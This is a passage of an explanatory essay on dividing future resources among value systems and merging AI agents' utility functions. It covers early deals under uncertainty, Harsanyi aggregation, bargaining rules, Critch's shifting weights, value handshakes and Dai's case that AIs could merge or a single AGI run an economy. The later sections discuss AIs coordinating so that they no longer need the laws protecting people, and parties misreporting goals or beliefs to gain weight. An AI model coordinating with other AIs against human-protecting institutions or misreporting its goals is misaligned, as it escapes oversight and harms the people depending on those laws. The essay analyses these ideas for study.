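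On the second premise, few people hold strongly exotic values, but the author thinks those who do have more than their share of wealth, political power and influence over AI. One value system could still defeat the others before any division took place. AI systems with alien goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, could also compete for the galaxies and make them harder for others to obtain.

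The most serious objections concern the third premise, resource compatibility. Some mundane values seem certain to stay tied to Earth. A pilgrim who wants to visit Mecca won't accept a copy of it in another galaxy. But other mundane values may become linear in resources when people reflect on them. With superintelligent help, people might come to think of the universe in terms of basic physics, where no place or time is special. They might grow fond of AI systems and stop caring whether a mind is biological. Even someone whose values never change might tell an AI to make as much money as possible, and the AI would then compete for the galaxies on her behalf.

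Selection could have the same effect without changing anyone's mind. The economist Robin Hanson argues that competition will eventually favour those who plan furthest ahead, since they save and invest while others consume. If people divide the universe only after a long period of such competition, few people with short-term, easily satisfied values may be left to claim a share. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that competition may not have time to have this effect if people make the main decisions soon.

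In the first example, if the home-loving party becomes linear before the deal, both parties want all 100 units and neither can gain by swapping them. If it becomes linear afterwards, it goes from having 100% of what it wants to having 1%, though nobody has taken anything from it. It would then have a strong reason to try to undo the deal. Dividing the resources early would make the third premise more likely, since values would have had less time to change, but it would make the fourth less likely, since they would have more time to change afterwards.

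The author is less worried about rivalry for status. People show off by owning expensive things rather than the greatest possible mass of things, and land near Earth would be scarcer and more expensive than distant galaxies. Rivals would also have a reason to agree on limits, because their ranking stays the same if they all grab more galaxies.

The reader who expected a war to have a single winner also objected that some people's ideals are harmful by other people's standards. If one person thinks wild nature is full of horrible suffering and another thinks a world managed by AI would be torture, they can't both be happy with what happens on Earth. The author replied that people who worry most about wild animals usually care about suffering everywhere, so they would gain more from controlling distant galaxies than they lost on Earth. That reply covers many cases, but not people who care above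 all about Earth. The author gives a harder case, in which some people would mourn if the Jewish Temple were never rebuilt on the Temple Mount, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. Both sides have modest demands, but they want the same hill, so giving them more resources elsewhere wouldn't resolve the conflict.

To make the division last, the author would stop information from the outer regions reaching the inner ones. Otherwise strange civilisations might offer trades or arguments that changed people's values, and ordinary concerns might come to seem trivial. But blocking information would also keep people in the inner regions ignorant of better lives they could lead, so the author suggests moving them to the outer regions when they die, if they would approve on reflection.

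The 5% estimate is very rough, as the author admits, and applies only to this layout. Value systems could also coexist in other ways, such as by dividing each galaxy or sharing one society.

### Deals that have to come early

Some gains from trade are available only while the parties are uncertain. A homeowner and an insurer can both benefit from a policy while neither knows whether lightning will strike the house, but after it strikes the insurer has no reason to sell one. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this to the period around an intelligence explosion, when AI might rapidly accelerate its own development. Forethought argues that some good deals would become impossible if humanity put off permanent decisions until it knew more, as many people think it should.

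In one example, Annie and Bob will each have either 100 units of resources or 10, with equal odds, depending on how rich society becomes. Annie's utility is linear in what she owns. Bob's is logarithmic, so he values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 31.6 units, although it pays 55 on average. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 units if society becomes rich, and Annie will pay Bob 8 if it doesn't. Annie will then have either 130 or 2, which averages 66. Bob will have either 70 or 18, which he values the same as a guaranteed 35.5. Once they know how rich society is, one of them will have nothing to gain from such a deal.

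Countries could make a similar deal while they are uncertain which of them will be powerful. Suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to take all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. If both have logarithmic utility, each would value the race the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer to have 5,000 each. An even split remains acceptable to both until one side's chance of winning reaches about 92%. At 99%, the stronger side would accept no less than about 91% of the resources.

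Forethought measures the gain from a deal as what is left after each side receives just enough to make it indifferent to racing. Of the 10,000 units, 9,800 are left at even odds, 6,016 when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and 879 at 99%. So if the odds are even today but the two sides expect news that will make one of them a 90% favourite, they lose over a third of the gain by waiting for it. Waiting also lowers the expected gain when one side is already ahead, because today's odds are the average of what the odds may be tomorrow, and a move towards certainty reduces the gain by more than an equal move towards even odds increases it. The stronger side may want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side would still benefit from offering it enough to settle now.

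These gains depend on assuming logarithmic utility. Powers with linear values, like Tomasik's paperclip and staple machines, would gain nothing from an even split except the chance to avoid a wasteful conflict.

Linear parties can still gain from trade if they value resources differently across possible futures, just as the parties in the first example gained by trading near and distant resources. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral view is correct, and that resources would then do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources the same either way. Each will have 50 units whether or not the view is correct. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if it is correct, and Ava agrees to give him 6 of hers if it isn't. This nearly doubles Ava's expected utility, from 545 to about 1,040, and raises Ben's slightly, from 50 to 50.4.

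Ava and Ben also need a way to decide whether the view is correct. Forethought suggests they could agree in advance to put the question to a particular AI model on a set date, and cancel the deal if it reached no conclusion. Both would have to trust the model's answer to a question that philosophers have never settled.

#### Would early deals preserve diversity?

Forethought argues that a deal between great powers would make the future more pluralistic. Without one, a single ruler might impose one set of values on everyone, leaving people nowhere else to go. A deal that kept two systems would allow comparison, competition and further moral trade between them.

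Deals between individuals can have the opposite effect. In the rich society, Annie owns 65% of her and Bob's combined resources instead of half, because Bob gave up part of his share there in exchange for security. If Ava's moral view turns out to be correct, she owns everything and Ben owns nothing. If many cautious people made deals like Bob's, people with linear values would control more of a rich future.

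Forethought thinks the main danger is that people will make binding commitments before they understand what they are giving up. Someone might sell her claim to a galaxy because she can't imagine wanting one, and later think of many things she could have done with it. If AI has taken over most work by then, she won't be able to earn the money to buy it back. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

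Forethought proposes several safeguards:

- People would have to pass a test showing that they understood a deal before they could make it.
- Courts or an agreed AI model could cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what people knew at the time. Someone who had simply been unlucky would still have to pay.
- Nobody could stake more than a set fraction of their future resources, perhaps 10%.

The limit looks particularly useful in the first example. After an even split, the home-loving party owns 50 units and could trade away at most 5. That would be enough to get the other half of the nearby unit, even at a rate of ten distant units per nearby unit. It would then have everything it wanted and would keep 44.5 distant units in case its values changed. But the other party would get only 54.5% of what it wanted, instead of 99%.

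Great powers could also limit an agreement to a fixed period and then renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica would turn out to be. But if one side became much stronger before the renegotiation, it could demand better terms, and the weaker side would lose much of the protection it had bargained for.

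#### Keeping the promise

A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that a power strong enough to take everything would also be strong enough to ignore its promise to share, and that powerful parties have often broken such deals. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in step, watch each other closely and retaliate against small violations. They could also hand enforcement to AI systems designed to punish violations even by the country that built them. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination would work, but nobody has tested these systems, and a country might develop a decisive technology in secret.

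Individuals have courts to enforce their contracts, but may not be able to pledge what they don't yet own. If governments auction the stars, people can pledge the money they have today. If governments give every citizen an equal claim to the stars, people will receive most of their wealth too late for early deals, and common-law courts generally don't let people sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. If nobody can sell the claims, people can trade only their political influence over how society uses the stars.

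In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader proposed that the United States and China jointly build a single superintelligent AI that pursues what is good, instead of dividing the future between them. The AI could also enforce the agreement. Another reader replied that two countries willing to cooperate that far should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do it safely. A joint AI would prevent broken promises only if neither country could take back control of it. The countries' different values would then survive only to the extent that they had been built into the AI's goal.

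## How would a merged utility function work?

If two countries or two AI systems build a joint AI, they have to decide what it should try to achieve. Dai suggested a weighted average of its makers' utility functions. For two parties with utilities U₁ and U₂, the joint AI would choose whatever makes

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

as large as possible, where w₁ and w₂ are positive weights that add up to 1. The hard part is agreeing on the weights, because a small change in them can decide who gets everything. The formula also needs changing if the parties disagree about facts.

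### Why add the utilities?

The usual argument for adding comes from an economist, Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He was asking how a society should rank outcomes, but his theorem applies equally well to a merged agent. It has four conditions:

- Each party maximises expected utility, which means it values a gamble at the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
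- The merged agent does the same.
- If every party is indifferent between two options, so is the merged agent.
- Everyone agrees on the probabilities.

If all four hold, the merged agent's utility must be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices. The weights are positive if the agent also sides with any party that has a preference when no other party objects. Mongin (1994) notes that Harsanyi repeatedly used this result to justify utilitarianism. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024), Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, but economists have since proved the theorem in several ways.

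An example shows why other formulas fail. Suppose the custodian of Tomasik's planet can bring about four outcomes. Total victory for either faction is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser. A good compromise is worth 60 to each faction, and a bad one is worth 40 to each. A coin toss between the two victories is worth 50 to each faction, as is a coin toss between the two compromises. Neither faction cares which coin the custodian tosses, so the custodian shouldn't care either. But if it multiplied the factions' utilities to favour balanced results, it would score both victories at 0 and the compromises at 3,600 and 1,600. It would then strongly prefer the toss between compromises, though neither faction does. A weighted sum gives 50 for both coin tosses, whatever the weights.

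The same formula appears if we start from the deals instead of the agent's preferences. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties choosing a policy for a machine they will own together. They want a *Pareto-optimal* policy, one on the Pareto frontier. We can plot each policy by its value to each party. The machine can pick between two policies at random, so every point on the line between two available points is available too. The available points therefore form a shape with no dents. At any point on the Pareto frontier, we can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives a pair of weights. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises some weighted sum of the two parties' values.

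So the parties still have to bargain over the weights, which the theorem doesn't settle. On Tomasik's curve, E = 100 − W²/100, a custodian that gives both factions a weight of one half picks the point with the largest total, 125, where the welfarists get 50 and the ecologists get 75. But the welfarists could expect 50 from fighting, so they would gain nothing from the merger.

### What fixes the weights?

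What equal weights mean depends on how we measure utility. *Measure of Morality* (2025) states the standard result that we can multiply a utility function by any positive number, and add any constant, without changing the preferences it describes. Suppose the ecologists count total victory as 1,000 instead of 100. They would still want the same things and accept the same gambles. But a custodian with equal weights would now value their victory at 500 and the welfarists' at 50. To cancel the change, it would have to make the ecologists' weight ten times smaller relative to the welfarists'.

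One remedy is to put everyone's utilities on the same scale. Peitler and Schlag set each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, then add the utilities with equal weights. They show why some such scale is needed with an example of five kindergarten children. Four can have 1,001 toys each if the fifth dies of an illness, or 1,000 each if the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer the extra toy, but on a scale that runs from a child's own death to the best thing that could happen to her, one more toy counts for almost nothing.

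The choice of scale can reverse a decision. In another of their examples, a monopolist sells to students and adults. Economists measure a customer's benefit by how much more she would have paid. If the firm charges students $20 and adults $35, the students' total benefit is $10,000 and the adults' is $61,250. If it has to charge everyone $30, the students get $2,500 and the adults $80,000, so the single price looks better in dollars. But each group could get much more if the firm sold at cost, and Peitler and Schlag measure benefits as a share of that maximum. On this scale, the single price lowers the students' score from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to about 0.33. If the groups are the same size, separate prices look better.

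For bargaining, Peitler and Schlag recommend scaling each party's utility from 0, for no deal, to 1, for the most it could get without leaving the others worse off than with no deal. The weights then depend on what each party would get with no deal (the disagreement point). A party can insist on more if it has a good alternative to the merger, or if it makes the other side's alternative worse through threats.

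Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule avoid the problem of scale in a different way. They pick a deal first, and we can work out afterwards which weights would have led a merged agent to choose it. Demuynck (2026), in *Bargaining Solutions*, a set of lecture notes, gives the conditions behind each. Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, is the only one that satisfies all of these:

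- No available deal is better for both parties.
- If the parties' situations are identical, they gain equally.
- Changing the scale of someone's utility makes no difference.
- Removing options that the parties wouldn't have chosen makes no difference.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. It keeps Nash's first three conditions but replaces the last with the requirement that neither party end up worse off when new options appear and the most each could gain stays the same.

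Nash's rule can violate this replacement condition. Suppose either party could gain at most 100, and the best balanced deal gives them 75 each. A new technology then allows a deal worth 100 to the first party and 70 to the second. Nash's rule switches to the new deal, because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75, and the second party loses 5 points because more options became available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead uses a lottery between the new deal and one that favours the second party, which gives each party about 77 on average.

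When the factions are evenly matched, the choice of rule makes little difference on Tomasik's curve. Nash's rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and Peitler and Schlag's sum all give the welfarists 60 or 61 and the ecologists 63 or 64. A custodian that gave the welfarists a weight of about 0.55 and the ecologists about 0.45, on the original scale from defeat to victory, would choose such a deal.

The rules' results differ more when one party is much more cautious than the other. Peitler and Schlag plot an example that we can read as two people dividing a pie, who both get nothing if they fail to agree. Nina's utility is the fraction of the pie she gets. Carl's is his fraction raised to the power 0.4, so half the pie gives him 76% as much utility as the whole pie.

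| Rule | Carl's share | Nina's weight | Carl's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 35% | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Nash | 29% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Equal weights on a 0-to-1 scale | 22% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Carl gets less than half under every rule, because a small slice already gives him much of what he wants. He gets least when the merged agent adds the scaled utilities, since it keeps moving pie to Nina as long as she gains more than he loses. None of these rules is neutral, so two parties that agree to merge fairly may still have to bargain over which rule to use.

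### Weights of 0.6 and 0.4

Once the parties have agreed on the weights, the outcome still depends on the shape of their values. Suppose Tomasik's paperclip and staple machines merge, with weights of 0.6 for paperclips and 0.4 for staples, and have one tonne of steel. Each machine's utility is the number of tonnes that go into its product. If x tonnes go into paperclips, the merged agent's utility is

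0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x

The merged utility rises with every extra gram of steel that goes into paperclips, so the merged agent uses all the steel for paperclips and makes no staples. It would do the same with weights of 0.51 on paperclips and 0.49 on staples.

Now suppose each party's utility is the natural logarithm of the steel it gets. The sum becomes

0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(1 − x)

This is largest when shifting a little steel from either party to the other no longer helps, which happens when 0.6/x = 0.4/(1 − x). The solution is x = 0.6, so the parties get 60% and 40% of the steel. Changing the weights to 0.51 and 0.49 would change the shares to 51% and 49%. The merged agent would never leave either party with nothing, because the logarithm falls without limit as a share approaches zero.

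If only one party has linear values, the result depends on how much there is to divide. Suppose the paperclip machine keeps its weight of 0.6, and a householder with logarithmic utility and a weight of 0.4 replaces the staple machine. The merged agent gives her steel until the next gram would add more to the sum as paperclips, which happens when she has two thirds of a tonne. That is most of the steel if there is only one tonne, but if there are 100 tonnes, the other 99.3% becomes paperclips.

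Fixed weights can also lead to unequal influence over time. Suppose two parties start with equal weights, but one values each year at 90% of the year before and the other at 99%. Seen from the start, the patient party's concerns count for 10% more each year relative to the other's, and for about 117 times as much after 50 years. The merged agent would therefore plan to serve the impatient party early and the patient one later. To carry out the plan, it has to remember how long it has been running, because it would change course if it started again with equal weights each year. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concludes more generally that such an agent's rewards must depend on its history as well as its present situation.

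### Drawing the weights by lot

If the staple machine already owned 40% of the steel, it wouldn't agree to weights of 0.6 and 0.4, because it would get nothing at any weight below 0.5. Above 0.5, it would get all the steel. At exactly 0.5, every way of dividing the steel gives the same total, so the merged agent has no reason to prefer a 60/40 split to any other.

The same thing happens when two people who value every cent equally divide a dollar. Each cent one person gains is a cent the other loses, so the Pareto frontier is a straight line. Bargaining rules can still choose a point on it. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* notes that when the possible outcomes form a triangle, as they do here, every standard solution satisfies midpoint domination, which requires that each party do at least as well as from a fair lottery between the two parties'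 best outcomes. If neither person gets anything when they disagree, that means 50 cents each. But no weights will make a merged agent prefer 50 cents each to every other split.

One proposal, from an online discussion of Dai's idea, is for the parties to bargain over the probabilities of different weights, then draw the weights once and build the merged agent with them. The two machines could agree on a 60% chance that paperclips get all the weight and a 40% chance that staples do. On average, each would then get as much steel as it already owns, so they would need another reason to merge, such as avoiding a destructive fight. The lottery would also produce only paperclips or only staples, whereas dividing the steel would produce some of each.

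Critch suggests changing the utility functions slightly so that the frontier curves. If the last gram of steel were worth 1% less to each machine than the first, weights of about 0.5005 and 0.4995 would give a 60/40 split. The merged agent would then make both products, but the weights have to be extremely precise. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, it would again make only paperclips.

### When the parties expect different things

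Everything so far assumes that the parties agree on the probabilities. If they don't, Harsanyi's argument no longer holds. Peitler and Schlag cite work by Mongin from the 1990s showing that, when people differ in both beliefs and values, a group can't in general respect all their unanimous preferences and still maximise expected utility as a single agent would.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2018 conference paper that builds on Critch's earlier work, Desai, Critch and Russell use an example about a cake to explain what goes wrong. Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon find a cake and decide who gets it. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, and half a cake is worth 20. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green. Bob thinks there is a 10% chance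 of red and a 90% chance of green.

If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20. They could instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if the cake looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each is 90% confident of getting the cake, an expected utility of 27, so both prefer this plan.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry it out. If Alice's weight is below one third, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever colour it sees. If her weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake, and if her weight is above two thirds, the robot gives her the whole cake. At the exact boundaries the robot is indifferent between two of these options, but Critch proves that even then, at least one of Alice and Bob expects less than 27 under any fixed weight.

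The solution is to let the weights change. Desai and colleagues prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal only if it works as though the machine multiplied each party's starting weight by the probability that party had given to what the machine then observed:

Alice's new weight : Bob's new weight = wₐ × Pₐ(observations) : w_b × P_b(observations)

The probabilities depend on what the machine has already done. The machine also has to use Alice's beliefs to judge how well an action will serve Alice, and Bob's beliefs to judge how well it will serve Bob.

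Their proof treats the two parties as a single imaginary decision-maker who doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. In one world, Alice's beliefs are correct and only her utility counts; in the other, the same is true of Bob. The starting weights are the decision-maker's initial probabilities for the two worlds. Its best policies are exactly the Pareto-optimal policies for Alice and Bob. After each observation, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each world by how likely the observation was in that world. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, every observation would multiply both weights by the same number, so their ratio would stay fixed and Harsanyi's formula would apply.

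The weights can shift quickly. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each, and two events happen, each of which Alice had given a 90% chance and Bob 10%. Alice's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405, and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, a ratio of 81 to 1, or 98.8% to 1.2%. If both have logarithmic utility and the machine now divides some resource between them, Alice gets almost 99% of it. A third such event would make the ratio 729 to 1. If the third event were instead one that Bob had given a 90% chance and Alice 10%, the ratio would return to 9 to 1.

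Desai and colleagues built a simple agent that works this way and put it on a grid representing a frozen lake. One owner wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move will succeed. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that a move fails 20% of the time. In a trial where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. The second owner had given a run of eight successes only about a 17% chance. In the other trial, moves could fail, and the first one did. The first owner, who had given failure a probability of zero, lost all influence at once, and the agent went to goal 2. Owners using this formula should therefore give at least some probability to anything that might happen.

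### Would the loser still agree?

Before the machine starts, both parties prefer shifting weights because each expects to win, but afterwards the loser may want to cancel the deal. Desai and colleagues recognised this problem. To estimate how the losing owner would have viewed the agent's progress, they ran 100 simulations from each position under that owner's beliefs. The owner of goal 2 would have stayed optimistic until the agent turned away, when the expected reward fell sharply. The owner of goal 1 would have lost hope after the first failed move.

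If Bob loses, he might think that his forecasts were sound and he was unlucky, and want his original weight back. Even if he accepts that Alice was the better forecaster, her success gives him no reason to want what she wants, and he still has to live with a machine that mostly serves her. He might honour the deal as people pay a lost bet, but he would get out of it if he could. A complete merger would give him no way out, but he might break a joint policy, and Alice should expect this before she signs one.

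The deal may also not have been a good one to begin with. Alice and Bob each expect 27, or 54 in total, but no way of dividing the cake gives them more than 40 between them, so at least one of them must be too optimistic. The bet is a Pareto improvement by their own beliefs, but an observer who thought red and green equally likely would think it makes them both worse off, since it gives each of them 15 on average and splitting the cake gives each a certain 20.

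Peitler and Schlag report that some economists resolve the conflict in such cases by weakening the requirement to follow unanimous preferences, while others weaken the standard of rationality for the group. Under the first approach, Alice and Bob's robot could average their forecasts, give red and green a 50% chance each, and split the cake. The robot would then deny them a deal they both wanted, on the grounds that they wanted it only because they disagreed about a fact.

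The parties could also try to settle their disagreement before they merge. Critch's proof assumes that each knows exactly what the other believes and neither wants to change their mind as a result. That is unrealistic if Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, because she might want to learn what he knows. Critch suggests she could accept a lower weight in exchange for the information. If superintelligent advisers made people disagree less about facts, as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect, the weights would shift less.

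If some disagreement remained, the parties could set a minimum weight for each of them, much as Forethought would limit the share of future resources that people can stake. With a minimum of 40% each, the robot would split the cake whatever it saw. By their own forecasts, Alice and Bob would each give up 7 points in return for never going without cake.

### Alternatives to a fixed sum

Some writers think a merged agent should average utilities in a different way. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, groups together several techniques that tend to maximise a geometric average, which multiplies quantities instead of adding them. Applied to a merger, this means maximising

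U₁^w₁ × U₂^w₂

where we measure each party's utility from its disagreement point. With equal weights this is Nash's rule. As *unpacking geometric rationality* explains, multiplying two utilities and taking the square root gives their geometric average, and taking a square root never changes which option comes out on top.

Geometric averaging is meant to protect each party's stake. If the paperclip and staple machines have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the merged agent maximises x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4. The logarithm of this product is 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(1 − x), the same expression as above, so the result is again a 60/40 split. Even though both machines have linear values, neither can lose everything, because zero utility for either makes the product zero. The machines also can't gain by rescaling their utilities, since multiplying one utility by ten doesn't change the ranking of options, but they still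 have to agree on what counts as zero.

Garrabrant also makes an ethical argument, based on choosing a deal before you know which party you will be. A utilitarian would choose the deal with the highest average utility across the parties you might become, and Garrabrant would choose the one with the highest geometric average. He regards this as a fairer basis for cooperation, because the geometric average drops sharply if any party gets almost nothing.

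The drawback appears when the parties want something they can't divide, such as a painting. Whether Alice or Bob gets it, the other's utility is zero, and so is the product. A fair coin toss gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5 and a product of 0.25, so the merged agent prefers tossing the coin to giving the painting to either of them. Peitler and Schlag show why no maximiser of expected utility can have this preference. If a toss is better than one of its two outcomes, the other outcome must be better than that one, and the two can't each be better than the other. A geometric agent would want to toss the coin again as soon as it landed, unless it had committed to accepting the result. Parties that draw their weights by lot avoid this problem, because they make the draw before the merged agent exists.

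*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online essay, defends the plain sum of utilities. CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. The essay argues that people who want to add a term for equality are relying on intuitions about how to distribute goods, which may not apply to utility. An extra dollar raises a poor person's utility more than a rich person's, so a sum of utilities will often favour the poor without any extra term. If the intuition still conflicts with Harsanyi's conditions, the essay recommends giving up the intuition.

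That argument works well for people whose utility is roughly logarithmic. It works less well for the staple machine, which gets nothing from a sum with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, no matter how the agent counts equality among goods. The staple machine can protect itself by insisting on a lottery or keeping its own steel, but only before it merges. A geometric average builds the protection into the merged agent's goal.

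Both kinds of average depend on the parties describing themselves honestly. Critch notes that Alice may exaggerate how well she would do without a deal to get a higher weight, and that parties may also misreport their beliefs. They can misreport their goals too. Someone who wants 6 units of a resource could build an AI that wants 12, then have it give up the extra 6 in exchange for a concession on something else.

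The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed an alternative that he calls coalitional agency. In his proposal, a larger agent is a coalition whose members keep their own goals and beliefs and make decisions through a procedure that gives them reason to report both honestly. Ngo intends this to protect the members' independence as well as their share of the result. The idea is still a research direction, and it has no formula as simple as Harsanyi's. The coalition would also still have to do some of the bargaining that a complete merger is supposed to eliminate.

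## Would AI agents merge rather than go on trading?

Dai's main reason for expecting AI systems to merge is that a complete merger would end the bargaining between them. He starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates *agency costs*, because employees have goals of their own. Staff may shirk and managers may expand their own departments, so the company has to keep paying people to monitor them.

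Dai thinks two AIs could avoid both kinds of cost, which would otherwise continue indefinitely, by building a third AI that wants exactly what they have agreed on. It would have no reason to shirk, and they would only have to check its goals once, while building it. Merging would therefore appeal more to AIs than to companies, and a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

Dai expects that checking a successor two AIs build together would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Both AIs can watch every step of the building, whereas an existing AI could hand over a doctored copy of its code. Minds that adopted one utility function instead of fusing would need a trusted third party to confirm that everyone had adopted it. Dai points out that mergers of this kind might stop at two blocs, because no third party would be left to check on them.

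He also sees a possible gap in the argument, which seems to treat intelligence as only the pursuit of fixed goals. He has argued elsewhere that this is wrong, since an intelligent being may also want answers to philosophical questions. He replies that an AI could settle such questions first and then maximise its remaining goals. But an AI that is still working out what it values can't tell a successor what to want, so it might put off merging for a very long time.

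### Firms, markets and one-off costs

Dai's choice between trading and merging resembles the one in Coase's explanation of why companies exist. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summarises the theory in *What fully automated firms will look like*: without companies, an employer would have to rehire everyone and rent a new office every morning. The easier it is to coordinate people inside a company, the larger the company can grow. But when AIs merge in Dai's sense, their values merge too, whereas the employees of merged human companies keep their own.

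Patel applies the theory to companies staffed entirely by AI. An AI chief executive could replace every middle manager with a copy of itself and then absorb what the copies learned. Patel expects such companies to be much larger than today's, but he doesn't think one of them will inevitably take over the economy. A company needs profits and losses to test whether its plans work, and one that grows too large may lose touch with the market. He also expects agency costs to reappear between shareholders and the AI, because the shareholders would know far less than the AI. He is only about 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such companies will work.

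Coase's theory implies that a firm stops growing when doing one more task itself would cost more than paying someone else to do it. AI could lower both costs, so easier coordination doesn't by itself favour merging.

Suppose two AIs own 1,000 units of resources between them and lose 1 unit a year to bargaining and enforcement. If building and checking a joint successor uses 50 units, the merger takes 50 years to save that much. If better technology cuts the loss from trading to 0.01 units a year, it takes 5,000 years. If the check leaves a 5% chance that the successor will want something neither parent wants, that adds an expected loss of about 50 units, however few resources the check used. A trader who catches a partner cheating can stop trading, but two AIs that have merged can't undo the merger, so Dai's argument needs a check that almost never fails.

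### Skipping the war

Rivals may also merge to avoid fighting. *Values handshakes*, an entry in the online forum LessWrong's glossary, quotes an example by the writer Scott Alexander. Humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. If the two met and fought, either could be destroyed. Even the winner would spend resources on weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks, and might end up too weak to resist a third party. The loser might also do terrible damage before it was beaten. If both AIs can predict who would win, they have little reason to fight.

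As with Tomasik's bull seals, a deal lets both sides divide what a fight would destroy. If a war over 100 star systems would ruin ten of them, and the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning the other 90, it would win 54 on average and its opponent 36. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gave the paperclip AI between 54 and 64.

The AIs could divide the territory and remain separate. Alexander's more ambitious option is a *value handshake*, in which both rewrite themselves as one superintelligence that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The merged AI could use each resource for the product it suited better, without trading, and a third party couldn't play one side off against the other. Its goal would need careful design, since an AI that maximized a plain sum, with weights of 0.6 for paperclips and 0.4 for thumbtacks, would make only paperclips.

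The merger would also remove the risk that one side breaks a treaty, because no separate party would be left to break it. Suppose the AIs agree to draw lots for everything at 60–40 odds instead of fighting. If the paperclip AI loses the draw, it may attack anyway. The thumbtack AI would then have to win both the draw and the war, each with a 40% chance, so its chance of ending up with everything would fall from 40% to 16%. A division of territory is also unsafe if one side later becomes strong enough to break it.

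The AIs still have to complete the merger, and whichever hands over its weapons first is at the other's mercy. Two AIs that meet in deep space have no third party to hold the weapons for them. They could transfer the weapons a little at a time, but until they finished they would be relying on each other's promises, just as traders do.

A treaty and a handshake would both leave a universe with paperclips and thumbtacks in it, but only the treaty would leave two independent agents and so preserve the diversity of value-holders.

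### Copies of one AI

Dai returned to the subject in 2019 with *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. He was replying to Hanson, who had compared living among far more capable robots to retiring abroad. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want a country that respects their property. Hanson hoped people would be safe if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people. Dai objected that AIs able to merge would not need laws to settle disputes between them, so they would have one less reason to maintain the laws that people depend on.

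In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai argues that a single artificial general intelligence (AGI) could take over much of an economy without merging with anyone. Large companies can spread their fixed costs over more customers, benefit more from network effects, and avoid charging a markup at every stage of production. Suppose one company has a monopoly on batteries and another on electric cars, production costs nothing, and customers will buy 100 − P cars at a price of P. The battery maker earns most by charging 50, and the carmaker then charges 75. They sell 25 cars and make 1,875 between them. A combined company would charge 50, sell 50 cars and make 2,500, so both the owners and the customers would do better.

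Human companies stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people. Ten people form 45 pairs who might misunderstand or mistrust each other, and a hundred form 4,950. Dai argues that an AI workforce loyal to one chief executive would eliminate almost all the costs, such as office politics and monitoring, that come from differences in values. He sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run everything. He thinks some countries may notice this, put all their productive resources under one AGI, and outcompete countries that don't.

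If copies of one AI drove its competitors out of business, diversity would suffer more than in a merger, because the losers' values would get no weight, whereas a merger gives each AI some weight in the combined goal. But if many people each had copies loyal to them, they could still trade with each other, and the number of value-holders would depend on who owned the AI.

### Could AIs check each other's goals?

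Critics of the merger argument doubt that AIs will have utility functions to combine. Today's leading systems are neural networks, whose goals nobody has written down. Even if a system behaves as though it maximises something, that goal may be hard to separate from the rest of the network. An AI that reads another's code might then learn little about whether the other will keep an agreement.

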